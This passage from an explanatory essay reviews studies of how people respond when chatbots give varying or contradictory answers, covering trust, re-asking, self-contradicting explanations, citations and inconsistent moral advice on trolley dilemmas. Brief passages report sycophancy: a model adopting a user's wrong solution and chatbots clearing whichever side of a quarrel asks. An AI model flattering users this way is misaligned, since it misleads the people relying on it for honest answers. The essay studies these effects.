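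The participants who asked about Jupiter saw the same main answer every time, with changes only in structure and emphasis. Several said their trust had held steady or grown. One said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the consistency meant the model might be using "a reliable source or database". The model was right about Jupiter, but a user who stops checking will miss any mistake that a model repeats. Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Their own logic puzzle example seems to be such a case.

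In an August 2025 Searchlight Institute survey of 2,301 American adults, 45% thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses (analysed further in *How do people think AI works?*, 2026). A contradiction should surprise either group more than it would surprise people who know that a model samples its answers.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar expectation among 20 students who used Microsoft's Copilot to look up information and plan a trip. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later, provided Copilot's sources had not changed. They also thought that rewording a question could change the answer, and they often blamed their own prompts when Copilot failed to find what they wanted. Outside an experiment,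 some users may therefore blame a contradiction on their wording and continue to trust the model. Participants in the study by Swoopes and colleagues had less reason to blame the wording, because the researchers had told them that the question was identical each time.

### Variation as a sign of knowledge or humanness

Some participants thought better of the model because its answers varied. One participant who asked about the lightbulb said that the ten answers offered more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not", and showed that the model was capable and knowledgeable. The same person said they would trust the model less if ten answers to a rarer question often disagreed. These views are compatible because answers can add different details without contradicting each other. Such details may well show that a model can provide more information than one answer contains, but a reader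 impressed by their range may not check whether they are true.

People were also more relaxed about differences in advice. One participant called the advice inconsistent because some answers recommended strict working hours and others more flexibility, but then conceded that the suggestions weren't mutually exclusive. Another said that seeing more answers increased their trust because "I can always find some information that I really approve of," whereas they might disapprove of a single answer.

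This is cherry-picking, though it does little harm here, since an engineer is well placed to judge which suggestion would suit their own life. Finding one answer they like is still a poor reason to trust the model more. If one answer in four would please a particular user, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten independent answers will, whether the advice is good or bad.

The same participant thought variation made the model seem more human, since a person asked something ten times would also word the answer differently. One reader found even the conflicting answers to the logic puzzle "very lifelike", although another called them "word salad".

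Older research is consistent with this. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people who read descriptions of gadgets saw the unpredictable ones as more human-like. A user who sees a chatbot as human-like might excuse a contradiction as they would a friend's change of mind. That would be a mistake if the same model gave both answers from the same information, because a friend usually has a reason for changing their mind, while the model's second answer may differ only by chance.

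Experience probably affects which interpretation people choose. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, studied reactions to nonsensical replies, a more extreme case than ordinary variation. According to the summary in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), people with a computer science background or long experience with language models treated such a reply as an error and carried on, while novices saw it as the model acting on its own, which unsettled them. Many of the people Swoopes and colleagues interviewed were computer scientists, and most of the group scored low on a questionnaire about seeing human qualities in animals, objects and machines. The public might therefore see varied answers as humanlike more often than these participants did.

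### When only the style changes

A chatbot can also change its style from one question to the next, answering one in bullet points and another in long paragraphs. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a paper on companion chatbots, argues that users may see frequent changes of style as randomness and trust the chatbot less. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026) looked for a link between inconsistency and trust among 31 graduate students from engineering courses at Purdue University.

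The students answered four verbal reasoning questions alone and then sixteen with help from a chatbot. They did not know that the researchers were sending its replies from a script. The replies came in four styles, each used for four questions:

- Standard replies were short bullet points with symbols such as ticks and crosses.
- Lengthy replies ran to four or five paragraphs.
- Unstructured replies listed points from the least relevant to the most relevant.
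- Ambiguous replies gave vague guidance and no definite answer.

The researchers varied the style without making the facts conflict. The style changed from one question to the next rather than between two answers to the same question, so the students were not resampling.

Afterwards, the students rated from 1 (never) to 5 (always) how often they had noticed inconsistencies. The average was 1.97, even though the researchers had built the changes into every session. Perhaps the students paid little attention to style, or they may have taken "inconsistencies" to mean conflicting facts, in which case a low rating would be accurate.

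Students who noticed more inconsistency also reported a larger effect on their trust (rank correlation ρ = .617, on a scale from −1 to 1). Noticing inconsistency was almost unrelated to the share of questions they answered correctly (ρ = .068). Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that changes of style can undermine trust even when performance doesn't suffer.

The wording of the trust question could account for part of the first correlation. The question was "Did inconsistencies in the AI's responses affect your trust in the information provided?", with answers from "none at all" to "a great deal". A student who noticed no inconsistencies would naturally choose "none at all". That alone would produce a positive correlation, even if noticing inconsistencies had no effect on trust. The scale also doesn't record whether trust rose or fell, although the researchers interpret higher scores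 as damage to trust.

Reported effects on trust averaged 3.35, well above the 1.97 for noticing inconsistency, which suggests that some students understood the trust question differently. Some of those who noticed little inconsistency may have said how much it would matter to them if they saw it.

Every student saw all four styles, so no comparison group used a consistent chatbot. A student who disliked the chatbot for some other reason might have remembered more inconsistencies and also reported a greater loss of trust. The ambiguous replies were a good reason to dislike it, because they were less helpful as well as different in style. When 29 of the students chose which features had affected their comprehension, 86% picked unstructured replies, 72% ambiguous ones and 48% inconsistent ones.

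The finding on accuracy is also weak, because with 31 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Accuracy doesn't measure reliance, since a student could get a question right by following the chatbot or by ignoring it. The study therefore can't show whether students who reported less trust relied on the chatbot less.

### What people count as the same answer

Neither study told its participants how different two answers had to be to count as inconsistent. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge this directly. The researchers gave each of 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts from real chatbot conversations to one of three small models with downloadable weights, and collected ten answers to each. Then 2,976 people in the United States each rated how close in meaning the two answers were in each of five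 pairs.

The scale ran from 0 for completely different meanings to 5 for completely equivalent ones. A 4 meant that only unimportant details differed, and a 3 meant that something important differed or was missing. At least five people rated each pair. The team dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. An answer's consistency was its average similarity to the other nine, and a prompt's consistency was the average of its ten answers' consistency scores.

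These ratings measure variation in general, so they don't show how often people saw a contradiction. The instructions gave "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" as an example of a 2, because the sentences share some details. If both describe the same flight, they contradict each other. But two answers that cover different aspects of a topic might easily receive a 2 or less even if both can be true. People didn't always rate even identical answers correctly. In a separate check, 17 of 20 participants rated an identical pair 5, and the other three rated it 4, 3 and 0.

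Researchers usually measure consistency with software, because asking thousands of people is expensive. Wu and colleagues compared the human ratings with four automatic measures. Two count overlapping words and phrases, and two use language models to compare meaning. Across all pairs, the measures' correlations with people's ratings were between 0.71 and 0.75, but the measures did much worse on some sets of answers than on others.

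| Model and prompts | Average answer length, in tokens | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, story questions | 19 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Gemma, story questions | 19 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Gemma, real prompts | 37 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Llama, real prompts | 46 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Mistral, story questions | 49 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Mistral, real prompts | 134 | 0.51–0.57 |

The measures matched people less well on real prompts than on story questions. Wu and colleagues speculate that this is because researchers have concentrated on artificial test questions. Answer length seems at least as good an explanation, because Mistral's longer answers to the story questions were about as difficult for the software as the other models' answers to real prompts. If so, the measures may do even worse on the much longer answers that today's chatbots often give.

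Averaging over many pairs helped somewhat. When the team scored each prompt as a whole, the best existing measure reached a correlation of 0.81. A new measure, which combines the probabilities the model gave to its own words, reached 0.82 without comparing several answers.

Newer software still does not fully match human experts on graded judgements. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model scored how closely the five answers in a set agreed. On 100 sets, its scores matched those of two human experts exactly 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time, with a correlation of 0.80.

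People and software agree much more often when the choice is yes or no. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that, across 1,072 pairs of wordings, human judgements of whether both asked exactly the same question matched the software's 97–98% of the time. That was an easier test, because the pairs were questions rather than answers, and they seem to have been rewordings that the software had already accepted. But whether two answers can both be true is also a yes/no question, so people and software might agree on it more often than on degrees of similarity.

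## Asking ChatGPT again to settle a question

Lee, Swoopes and their colleagues decided which answers their participants would read. Outside an experiment, a user normally discovers a contradiction only by going back to the chatbot with the same question. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people do this with ChatGPT. They then ran an experiment with 308 people that shows how a contradiction inside a single answer affects reliance. (This is a different team from the one that tested chatbots' security advice.)

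### How often people ask again

Some people test an answer by asking the model again. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they recognise false or made-up answers. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% described a way of checking. Most of these involved other sources, such as lecture slides, but about 30% involved going back to the same model to ask again, request a source or ask how confident it was. One student took an answer that kept changing as a sign that the model was guessing.

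Like semantic entropy, this local detection misses wrong answers that a model repeats every time. The students were also describing their own habits to a researcher, and their course had taught them more about computers than most users know.

Records of real conversations suggest that users don't question most answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify what users wrote after 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases. That figure includes "Are you sure?", but the study doesn't count repeated questions separately, and the records can't show whether users checked elsewhere.

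The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that users rarely just repeat a question. Participants could write a follow-up question after each answer, and the team sorted 200 of these questions by type. Only two simply repeated the original question, while 61% asked about related content and 28.5% requested sources or explanations. People may therefore come across contradictions more often while asking about details than by deliberately asking the same question again.

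### Sixteen people with three questions each

The 16 participants in the first study ranged from people who had only heard of language models to self-described experts. In June 2024, each answered three questions with the help of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's latest model, while thinking aloud. One was a general question, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, one was about health or law, and one was a math problem. None of the participants knew the answers beforehand. They could send as many messages as they liked, start new chats and open any sources ChatGPT gave them, but the team asked them not to search the web themselves.

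ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. Its first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants accepted it in 9. In the remaining task, ChatGPT gave no answer at first, and the participant got it wrong. People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 6.15 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.97 for those who accepted a right one.

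Participants then repeated the same tasks with follow-up prompts. The team suggested some, including "Explain step by step", a request for supporting sources, and "I think you are wrong. Try again." One participant ran out of time for one task, leaving 47 repeats.

Final answers changed in only three of the 47, each time from wrong to right. At least 11 answers were wrong after the first round, so most of the mistakes remained after the second. In two of the three corrections, ChatGPT was wrong in the first round and right in the second. In the third correction, it was wrong in both rounds, and the participant found the right answer after several exchanges.

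Confidence changed far more often than answers did. It rose in 19 tasks, fell in eight and stayed the same in 20. In the three tasks where the answer changed, confidence held steady or rose slightly, so in all eight tasks where people became less confident, they still submitted their earlier answer. This resembles the gap between trust and reliance, although confidence in one's own answer isn't quite the same as trust in the chatbot.

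People said they became more confident because ChatGPT gave the same answer several times, they had seen sources, or they simply had more information. They became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer or when its sources were broken or disreputable. Kim and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell how many of the eight drops in confidence came from a contradiction.

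Getting the same answer twice in one chat is weaker evidence that the answer is right than these participants seem to have assumed. When someone asks again in the same chat, the model's input includes its first answer, which makes a matching second answer more likely. The earlier estimate that two matching answers are right 94% of the time is for answers from separate chats.

A changed answer is also hard to interpret. If ChatGPT reverses itself after a user writes "I think you are wrong", it may only be going along with the user. A student surveyed by Shoufan and Esmaeil complained that a model will adopt a user's wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". Kim and colleagues attribute the changes they saw partly to chance and partly to what participants had written. Asking the question in the same words in a new chat is a better way to check whether the model's answer is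 stable.

### Tesla, Dropbox and two dates

One participant had to find out whether Tesla debuted its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first gave the car's debut year as 2008 and later as 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates lead to opposite answers. The participant noticed the contradiction, spent three more rounds checking individual facts and correctly concluded that the car came first.

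Both years have some basis, since Tesla unveiled its Roadster in 2006 and began delivering it in 2008. The contradiction was therefore a clue that the question was difficult because it was unclear which event counts as a debut. Asking about each date gave the participant something to reason with, whereas repeating the whole question might just have produced another "before" or "after". This is probably the best outcome a contradiction can have, because the user doubted the answer to one question, looked for the cause and resolved it.

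Another participant, who knew a lot about language models and used them daily, drew a broader conclusion. After noticing a contradiction, they submitted a different answer from ChatGPT's and said that since it didn't answer such simple questions consistently, "I don't trust it as much." Their distrust may not have been general, though, because in another task they thought ChatGPT's explanation was good enough to hand in as homework.

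Some of these questions were less simple than they looked. ChatGPT said both that Paris had hosted the Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted twice. The second answer was correct in June 2024, but Paris was a month away from its third Games. A user who asked in June and again in September could have received conflicting answers that were both right when given.

Participants who noticed a contradiction often asked further questions, which people in Lee and colleagues' experiment could not do. It is unclear whether further questions usually help. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help, and reports that those who went beyond one turn of conversation were significantly less likely to answer correctly. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. People probably ask more about questions they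 find hard, so this doesn't show that asking more caused the mistakes, but it also doesn't support the idea that persistence alone leads people to the right answer.

### When an answer contradicts itself

Kim and colleagues registered their design and analysis before collecting data in August 2024. The 308 participants, all adults in the United States, each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. They had help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose answers the team had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Half of its answers included an explanation and half included links to sources, so some had both and some had neither. Participants never learned which answers were right.

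The team hadn't planned any contradictions, but on rereading the material they found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves:

- One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
- One stated that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
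- One stated that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation did not contradict itself. When it did, they agreed 69.7% of the time, close to the roughly 73% for wrong answers with no explanation.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in the explanations for three particular questions, and people may have had different hunches about those questions than about the other nine. All 155 responses to self-contradicting explanations concern the same three short texts, so they are weaker evidence than 155 responses to many different texts would be.

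The contradictions also revealed the right answer. Brazil's 213 million people are about half of the continent's 430 million, as one participant pointed out. So agreement may have fallen partly because people worked out the answer, which they could do without changing their opinion of Theta. A user who gets "yes" from one chat and "no" from another often has no such information.

Seven in ten people gave the wrong answer despite the contradiction. Some of them may not have been relying on Theta, because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided.

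Three out of 12 is also not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots contradict themselves in ordinary use. The team told ChatGPT which answer to defend so that they would have matching sets of right and wrong explanations. A model may well contradict itself more often when it defends an answer it would not otherwise have given.

### The same assistant with planned contradictions

A later experiment with Theta fixes the main weakness by controlling for whether Theta was right. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 604 American adults in August 2025, none of whom used chatbots more than about twice a week. The researchers prepared four explanations for each of the same 12 questions, so that both the right and the wrong answer had a consistent version and a self-contradicting one. Each participant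 saw two answers of each type, assigned at random.

| | Consistent explanation | Self-contradicting explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as Theta | 85% | 62% |
| Answered correctly | 45% | 45% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 22% | 43% |
| Average time per question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Theta was right exactly half the time in each column, so a person who ignored it would still have agreed with it half the time, whatever they believed. Measured from that 50% baseline, the fall in agreement from 85% to 62% means the contradictions removed about two thirds of Theta's influence.

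But people were no more accurate, because contradictions made them doubt right and wrong answers about equally. With two possible answers, rejecting Theta's meant choosing the other one, so the right answers people rejected offset the wrong ones they avoided.

If an assistant is usually right, this kind of indiscriminate doubt makes people less accurate. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, with contradictions spread evenly over right and wrong answers, the same fall in agreement would have lowered people's accuracy on the self-contradicting answers by about 18 percentage points. Doubt becomes useful when contradictions occur mainly in wrong answers. In the earlier experiment, they occurred in three of the 12 wrong explanations and none of the 12 right ones, which fits that pattern, but the sample is far too small to confirm it.

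Some of the 62% probably never noticed the contradiction. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the self-contradicting explanations, with instructions to put the contradiction mid-paragraph, where only a careful reader would catch it. One explanation began with the claim that people can dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica, then mentioned that the government had completely banned diving there, then described licensed diving tours. The team did not report how many people spotted the contradictions, so the effect on those who did could be considerably larger.

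Knowing how a model works may make people respond more strongly to a contradiction. Three quarters of the participants watched a video of up to five minutes about language models. One version explained that a model chooses each word by probability and can therefore give different responses to the same input. Its viewers agreed with 57% of self-contradicting answers and 87% of consistent ones. They became more suspicious of the self-contradicting answers, but not of Theta in general.

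We can't attribute this to the remark about sampling alone. Another version of the video, which presented language models as tools, also mentioned randomness and advised viewers to ask again if they were unhappy with an answer, but the team reports no similar effect for it. The first video's step-by-step account of how a model produces text may explain the difference.

### One answer or two

Neither experiment with Theta gave people a second answer to the same question, so both are only indirect evidence about the effect of asking again. An answer that contradicts itself still has one main conclusion, usually in its first sentence, which an unsure reader can fall back on. Two contradictory answers give the reader two conclusions with equal standing, so a contradiction between answers should reduce reliance more than one within an answer.

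The available numbers aren't enough to test that prediction. Lee and colleagues found a fall from about 95% to about 70% when one passage in three contradicted the other two, which is close to the fall with Theta. But they counted only people who had started with a different answer, and when the passages split two to one, those people had a majority to follow.

Theta's 50% accuracy happens to match the chance that each of two opposite yes/no answers is right, so a user loses nothing by doubting both. As with Theta, however, the doubt doesn't tell them which answer to choose. To do better than chance, they need more information, as the participant with the Tesla question did.

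A contradiction within an answer is also easier to find than one between two answers, because anyone who reads closely can see it. When two answers contradict each other, each can be coherent on its own, and coherent explanations were the most persuasive in both experiments. If newer models contradict themselves less within an answer, asking again will become a more important way to expose their unstable answers, though few people seem to do it.

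Both experiments also withheld feedback, so they can't show how people react once they know an assistant has been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that repeated errors may change reliance less than one would hope.

### Sources as a warning sign

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but a good source can also show the right answer. In the think-aloud study, participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 tasks across both rounds. They had checked sources in seven of these tasks. In the other four they used other methods, such as asking ChatGPT repeatedly about one piece of information. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a problem about grains of rice on a Go board until sources showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

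The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows the same advantage. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources lowered agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 73%. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which the planned contradictions in the later experiment did not. Sources helped less when Theta also gave an explanation, lowering agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 77% and hardly changing agreement with right answers.

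Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on at least one in only 26% of the tasks that offered any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though the people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Even they usually answered incorrectly in these cases, although the team had found the sources relevant and mostly accurate.

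ChatGPT now gives sources much more readily than it did in the summer of 2024, when participants often had to ask for them. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that ChatGPT gave an average of 27.3 citations without being asked. But people still seldom open them. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, and their satisfaction stayed high.

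Unlike a contradiction that users don't notice, a source they don't open can do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations raised people's trust even when chosen at random, but that trust was lower when people checked them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a nationally representative US sample, likewise found that links increased trust even when they were wrong or invented by the AI.

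Showing people the evidence may not be enough either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an answer about research papers to the evidence for it. Its 26 users reported less trust in the language model than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The study was small, and its participants were short of time, so it could have missed a modest change.

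Checking can also give people false confidence. In another experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, including the wrong ones.

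## Contradictory moral advice seen one answer at a time

People who ask a chatbot the same question twice may notice a contradiction. Usually, though, the opposite answers go to separate users who never compare them, so neither user has any reason to doubt the model, and each may act on the answer they got. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, recreated this situation with advice on a moral dilemma, where readers can't look up the right answer.

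### Six answers about one life and five

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

The researchers changed the wording between attempts, so this was not pure resampling. They asked in one version whether the sacrifice would be right, and in another what to do if forced to choose. The contradictions could have come from the wording, chance or both. Two real users would also word the question differently, so the experiment resembles ordinary use, but it does not show how often ChatGPT contradicted itself. The model has also long since been replaced.

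A week later, 1,851 US residents each read one of the six answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

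The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, which they described as an AI-powered chatbot. For the others, they removed every mention of ChatGPT and attributed the same text to a "moral advisor", whom most readers presumably took to be a person. Two dilemmas, two sources and six answers made 24 conditions.

The team analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both their adviser and the advice. They had planned this restriction in advance, but it may exaggerate the effect. Someone who opposes the sacrifice might misremember advice in favour of it as advice against it, and the analysis would then exclude a person the advice had not persuaded.

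### How far the advice moved people

The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. The team's follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports that 63% of people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT approved of pushing the stranger after reading an answer in favour of the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading one against it. For advice attributed to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

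On those figures, two people who had read opposite answers from ChatGPT would disagree about the push 57% of the time, compared with about 42% if both had read answers on the same side. Much of the disagreement would exist anyway, but the contradiction would add about 15 percentage points.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference, which is clearly true of the switch dilemma (p = 0.622). In the bridge dilemma, however, the gap between the two kinds of advice was 38 percentage points when attributed to ChatGPT and 55 when attributed to the moral advisor, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Knowing that a chatbot wrote the advice may well have weakened its influence there, but the influence was still large.

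### Whether people knew they had been influenced

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. That figure alone doesn't show that self-deception was widespread.

If advice only ever moves people towards its own side, the 38-point gap means that 38% of people would approve of the push after one answer and disapprove after the other. Each of them would have made one of those two judgments without any advice, so on average only half of them, or 19% of all readers, received the answer that changed their mind. If exactly those 19% had admitted it, about 81% would have said that the advice made no difference.

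Better evidence comes from the judgments that people thought they would have made without advice. These judgments still differed according to which answer people had read, in both dilemmas and for both sources. They should have been much the same if the people who admitted being influenced were the ones the advice had really moved. The gap was smaller than in the actual judgments only for the moral advisor in the bridge dilemma. People had apparently adopted a view that depended on the answer they were given and believed they had held it all along.

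Participants were more likely to suspect that the advice had influenced others than themselves. Only 67% thought the other people in the study would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### Advice without an argument

The follow-up, run in May 2023 with 1,269 people, tested whether advice needs an argument to influence people. Participants read advice on the bridge dilemma taken from the December 2022 answers, some with an argument and some without. The advice moved judgments either way, so people don't need to find a chatbot's reasoning convincing to be influenced by it. Learning to spot weak arguments may therefore protect users less than one would hope.

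Neither of this team's experiments seems to show how people would have judged without advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a no-advice comparison in Japan. First, 111 people judged both dilemmas without advice, and 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% of the push. Another 1,814 people then each read advice on one of four decisions and were told it came from either ChatGPT or an expert. GPT-4 had written the advice, arguing for whichever side Ikeda requested.

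In the switch dilemma, advice moved judgments in both directions. In the bridge dilemma, it had no significant effect, and with roughly 100 people in each group, the study would very likely have detected a gap of 38 points. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome a strong negative feeling about pushing someone, and that this resistance could be greater in Japan. Advice also had an effect outside moral questions, making people more willing to choose a male surgeon with 20 years of experience over a female surgeon with 30.

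A later Japanese experiment makes the cultural explanation less likely. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over judged both dilemmas, then saw an argument by GPT-4o against each judgment. 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma. These participants read the argument aloud after an experimenter had reminded them of their first answer, which may have pressured them to reconsider. No comparison group judged twice without an argument, so some of the reversals might have happened anyway.

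Neither Ikeda nor Tamura and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to change their judgment. In Ikeda's study, the people who changed tended to be those who generally find decisions difficult and second-guess them. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, they tended to be those who had found the dilemma hard. Ikeda counted a change only when people said they would have chosen differently without the advice, so that analysis misses any influence they were unaware of. Tamura and colleagues avoided this problem by recording a judgment before showing the argument, and trust still did not predict who changed. A questionnaire about trust may therefore be a poor way to predict whom a chatbot will influence.

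### What a single answer leaves out

Each participant in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues saw only one of ChatGPT's contradictory answers, so they could not have concluded from the contradiction that ChatGPT was unreliable, on this question or in general, or chosen the answer they preferred. The contradiction affected what they believed but not their opinion of the model.

We don't know how the same people would have reacted to seeing both answers. The Nobel laureate experiment suggests that seeing the conflict would have made them less willing to follow either one, but the question in that experiment had a right answer. On a moral dilemma, readers might take two opposing arguments as a fair account of a real debate, particularly if one response contained both. They might be more suspicious of two separate answers that each confidently recommended a different choice.

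In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, an early version of their paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) note earlier evidence that people become careful about an AI after seeing it make a mistake, but they doubt that users will discover ChatGPT's inconsistency through repeated use. In the published version, they recommend teaching people to ask a chatbot for alternative arguments, which would show them the opposing case. They did not test whether this weakens the influence of the first answer.

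Tamura and colleagues came close to testing how people react when they learn that an AI has argued both sides. After the experiment, the team told participants that it had prepared an AI argument for each side, so that everyone would see an argument against whatever they chose. But participants had already made their final judgments, and the team reports no measure of how the news affected their opinion of the AI or of their own reversal.

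### How consistent moral advice is now

Two of the same researchers later did the pure resampling that the first study lacked. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models identical yes-or-no questions about each dilemma 1,000 times.

| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
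| GPT-4o, bridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-mini, bridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Two people asking GPT-4o about the switch dilemma would have received opposite answers about 25% of the time. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was consistent on the switch dilemma but not on the bridge dilemma, where GPT-4o had been consistent and about 16% of pairs would now have received opposite answers. Consistency on one moral question evidently doesn't carry over to a closely related one.

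These models are also old, and newer ones appear more consistent. Madur (2026, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each with reasoning switched on and three times with it off or at a minimum. Within each setting, a model's verdict varied on zero to seven scenarios. When Madur reworded ten scenarios, every model gave the same verdict on at least nine.

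However, three samples will miss many contradictions. A model that gives the minority verdict one time in ten would still give three matching verdicts 73% of the time. Madur also ran three of the five models at a temperature of 0, below the usual chat setting. Many of the scenarios were famous and were probably in the models' training data.

The choice of chatbot may now be a larger source of conflicting advice. With reasoning off or at a minimum, at least one model disagreed with the others on 21 of Madur's 100 scenarios. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash approved of pushing the stranger, while the other four models did not. Two people using different chatbots could therefore get opposite advice even if neither chatbot ever contradicted itself.

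Steady differences like these could affect people more than random ones, because a user who asks one chatbot many questions will keep getting advice that leans the same way. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to reason from moral rules and the other from consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and by 0.98 in their inclination towards good outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of them may have remembered their earlier answers.

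Everyday quarrels are probably more informative about ordinary use than trolley problems are. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study tested four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a temperature of 0.4. The models gave different verdicts on about 4% to 13% of posts when the same text was repeated. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

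The format of the question mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models a post without asking for a verdict, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of responses to the original posts assigned no blame at all. Tests that require a yes-or-no answer may therefore show sharper contradictions than people see in conversation, where the advice is often supportive and vague.

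Smaller models can be much less consistent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons between answers from three small open models. But they varied both the moral tension and the style of the questions, so some of those differences may have been reasonable.

### When both sides of a quarrel ask

Hidden contradictions can also arise because a chatbot tends to side with whoever is asking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from the same Reddit forum and presented each from both sides. In one conflict, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and in the matching version the mother asked whether she had been wrong to go.

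The researchers required a one-word verdict and counted how often a model cleared both parties. DeepSeek cleared both in 43% of conflicts through its consumer app and in 82.3% through its developer interface. The two verdicts could both be true if nobody was at fault, an option the format didn't offer, but the forum's users had blamed one side in each of these conflicts.

Asking again would seldom expose this kind of contradiction, because the mother would tell her own side of the evening each time and the chatbot would probably say again that she was not at fault. To see the contradiction, she would have to give the chatbot her child's version or read the answer her child had received.

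## A judge who asked the same question thirty times

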